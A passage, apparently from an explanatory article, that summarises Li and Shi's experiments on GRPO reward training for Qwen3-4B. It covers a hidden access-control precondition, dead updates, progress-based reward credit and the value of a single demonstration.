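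Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, built a task with such a step for Qwen3-4B, another small language model. The model has to write to a protected file, but it must first read an access-control file and then request access. If it skips either step, the computer reports that the write succeeded, but the file stays the same. This is harsher than DoorKey, where an agent that toggles the door without the key can see that the door is still locked.

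Before any training, the model never read the access file, even when the prompt stated the rule.

#### Why the reward could not help

Li and Shi trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Attempts that do better than average become more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing, which Li and Shi call a dead update.

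They compared three forms of reward training. The first rewarded only the final outcome. The second, DAPO, discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and generates new ones. The third added a credit for verified progress, such as reading the access file, so that the reward was

R = O + βΦ

where O is the outcome, Φ is the progress score and β sets its weight. The variance of R within a group, which determines whether the model can learn from it, is

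Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When every attempt fails, O is always zero and only the middle term remains. The progress score can still separate better attempts from worse ones, but only if some get further than others.

For comparison, Li and Shi used a chain of four file operations that the untrained model completed about 8% of the time. The table gives the share of dead updates in both tasks, averaged over three runs.

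| Training method | Dead updates, four-step chain | Dead updates, hidden precondition | Final success, hidden precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome only | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| DAPO | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| progress credit | 8% | 76% | 0% |

On the four-step chain, the model already had some chance of getting every step right, and the progress credit made learning several times faster. DAPO reduced dead updates only slightly and had to generate 5.6 times as many attempts as it used.

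All three methods ended with no successes on the hidden precondition. The progress credit would have rewarded the model for reading the access file, but the model never read it. In the 24% of updates that were not dead, attempts must have differed in some other way, and training on those differences didn't lead the model to the missing step.

A single demonstration, which a program wrote from the rule, was enough to change this. After training with it, the model succeeded on every held-out test. The demonstration made the step likely enough for the model to try it, and the reward could then reinforce it.

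#### Rare steps and missing steps

It is not obvious why Qwen3-4B ignored a rule in its prompt when Jev followed one perfectly in DoorKey. One likely reason is that Jev chose from a list of seven actions that always included the right one, while Qwen had to produce the right command itself. Qwen3-4B is also a very small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might well have read the access file when told to. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what reward training can do with a missing step than of which steps models miss.

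Researchers can check for this problem before training by running the untrained model repeatedly and looking for differences in progress between runs. Li and Shi did this on a set of software bugs, each with several hidden tests, where the natural progress score is the share of tests that pass. A model with 30 billion parameters passed no tests in 156 attempts, so a progress reward would have been zero every time.

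We can't tell from a run of failures like this whether success is impossible or only rare. If every attempt had the same chance of passing a test, that chance could still be almost 2%. About one in seven groups of eight attempts would then include a pass, which is slow but usable for training. If the chance were one in a million, the first pass would take about 125,000 groups on average, and a demonstration would be far more efficient.
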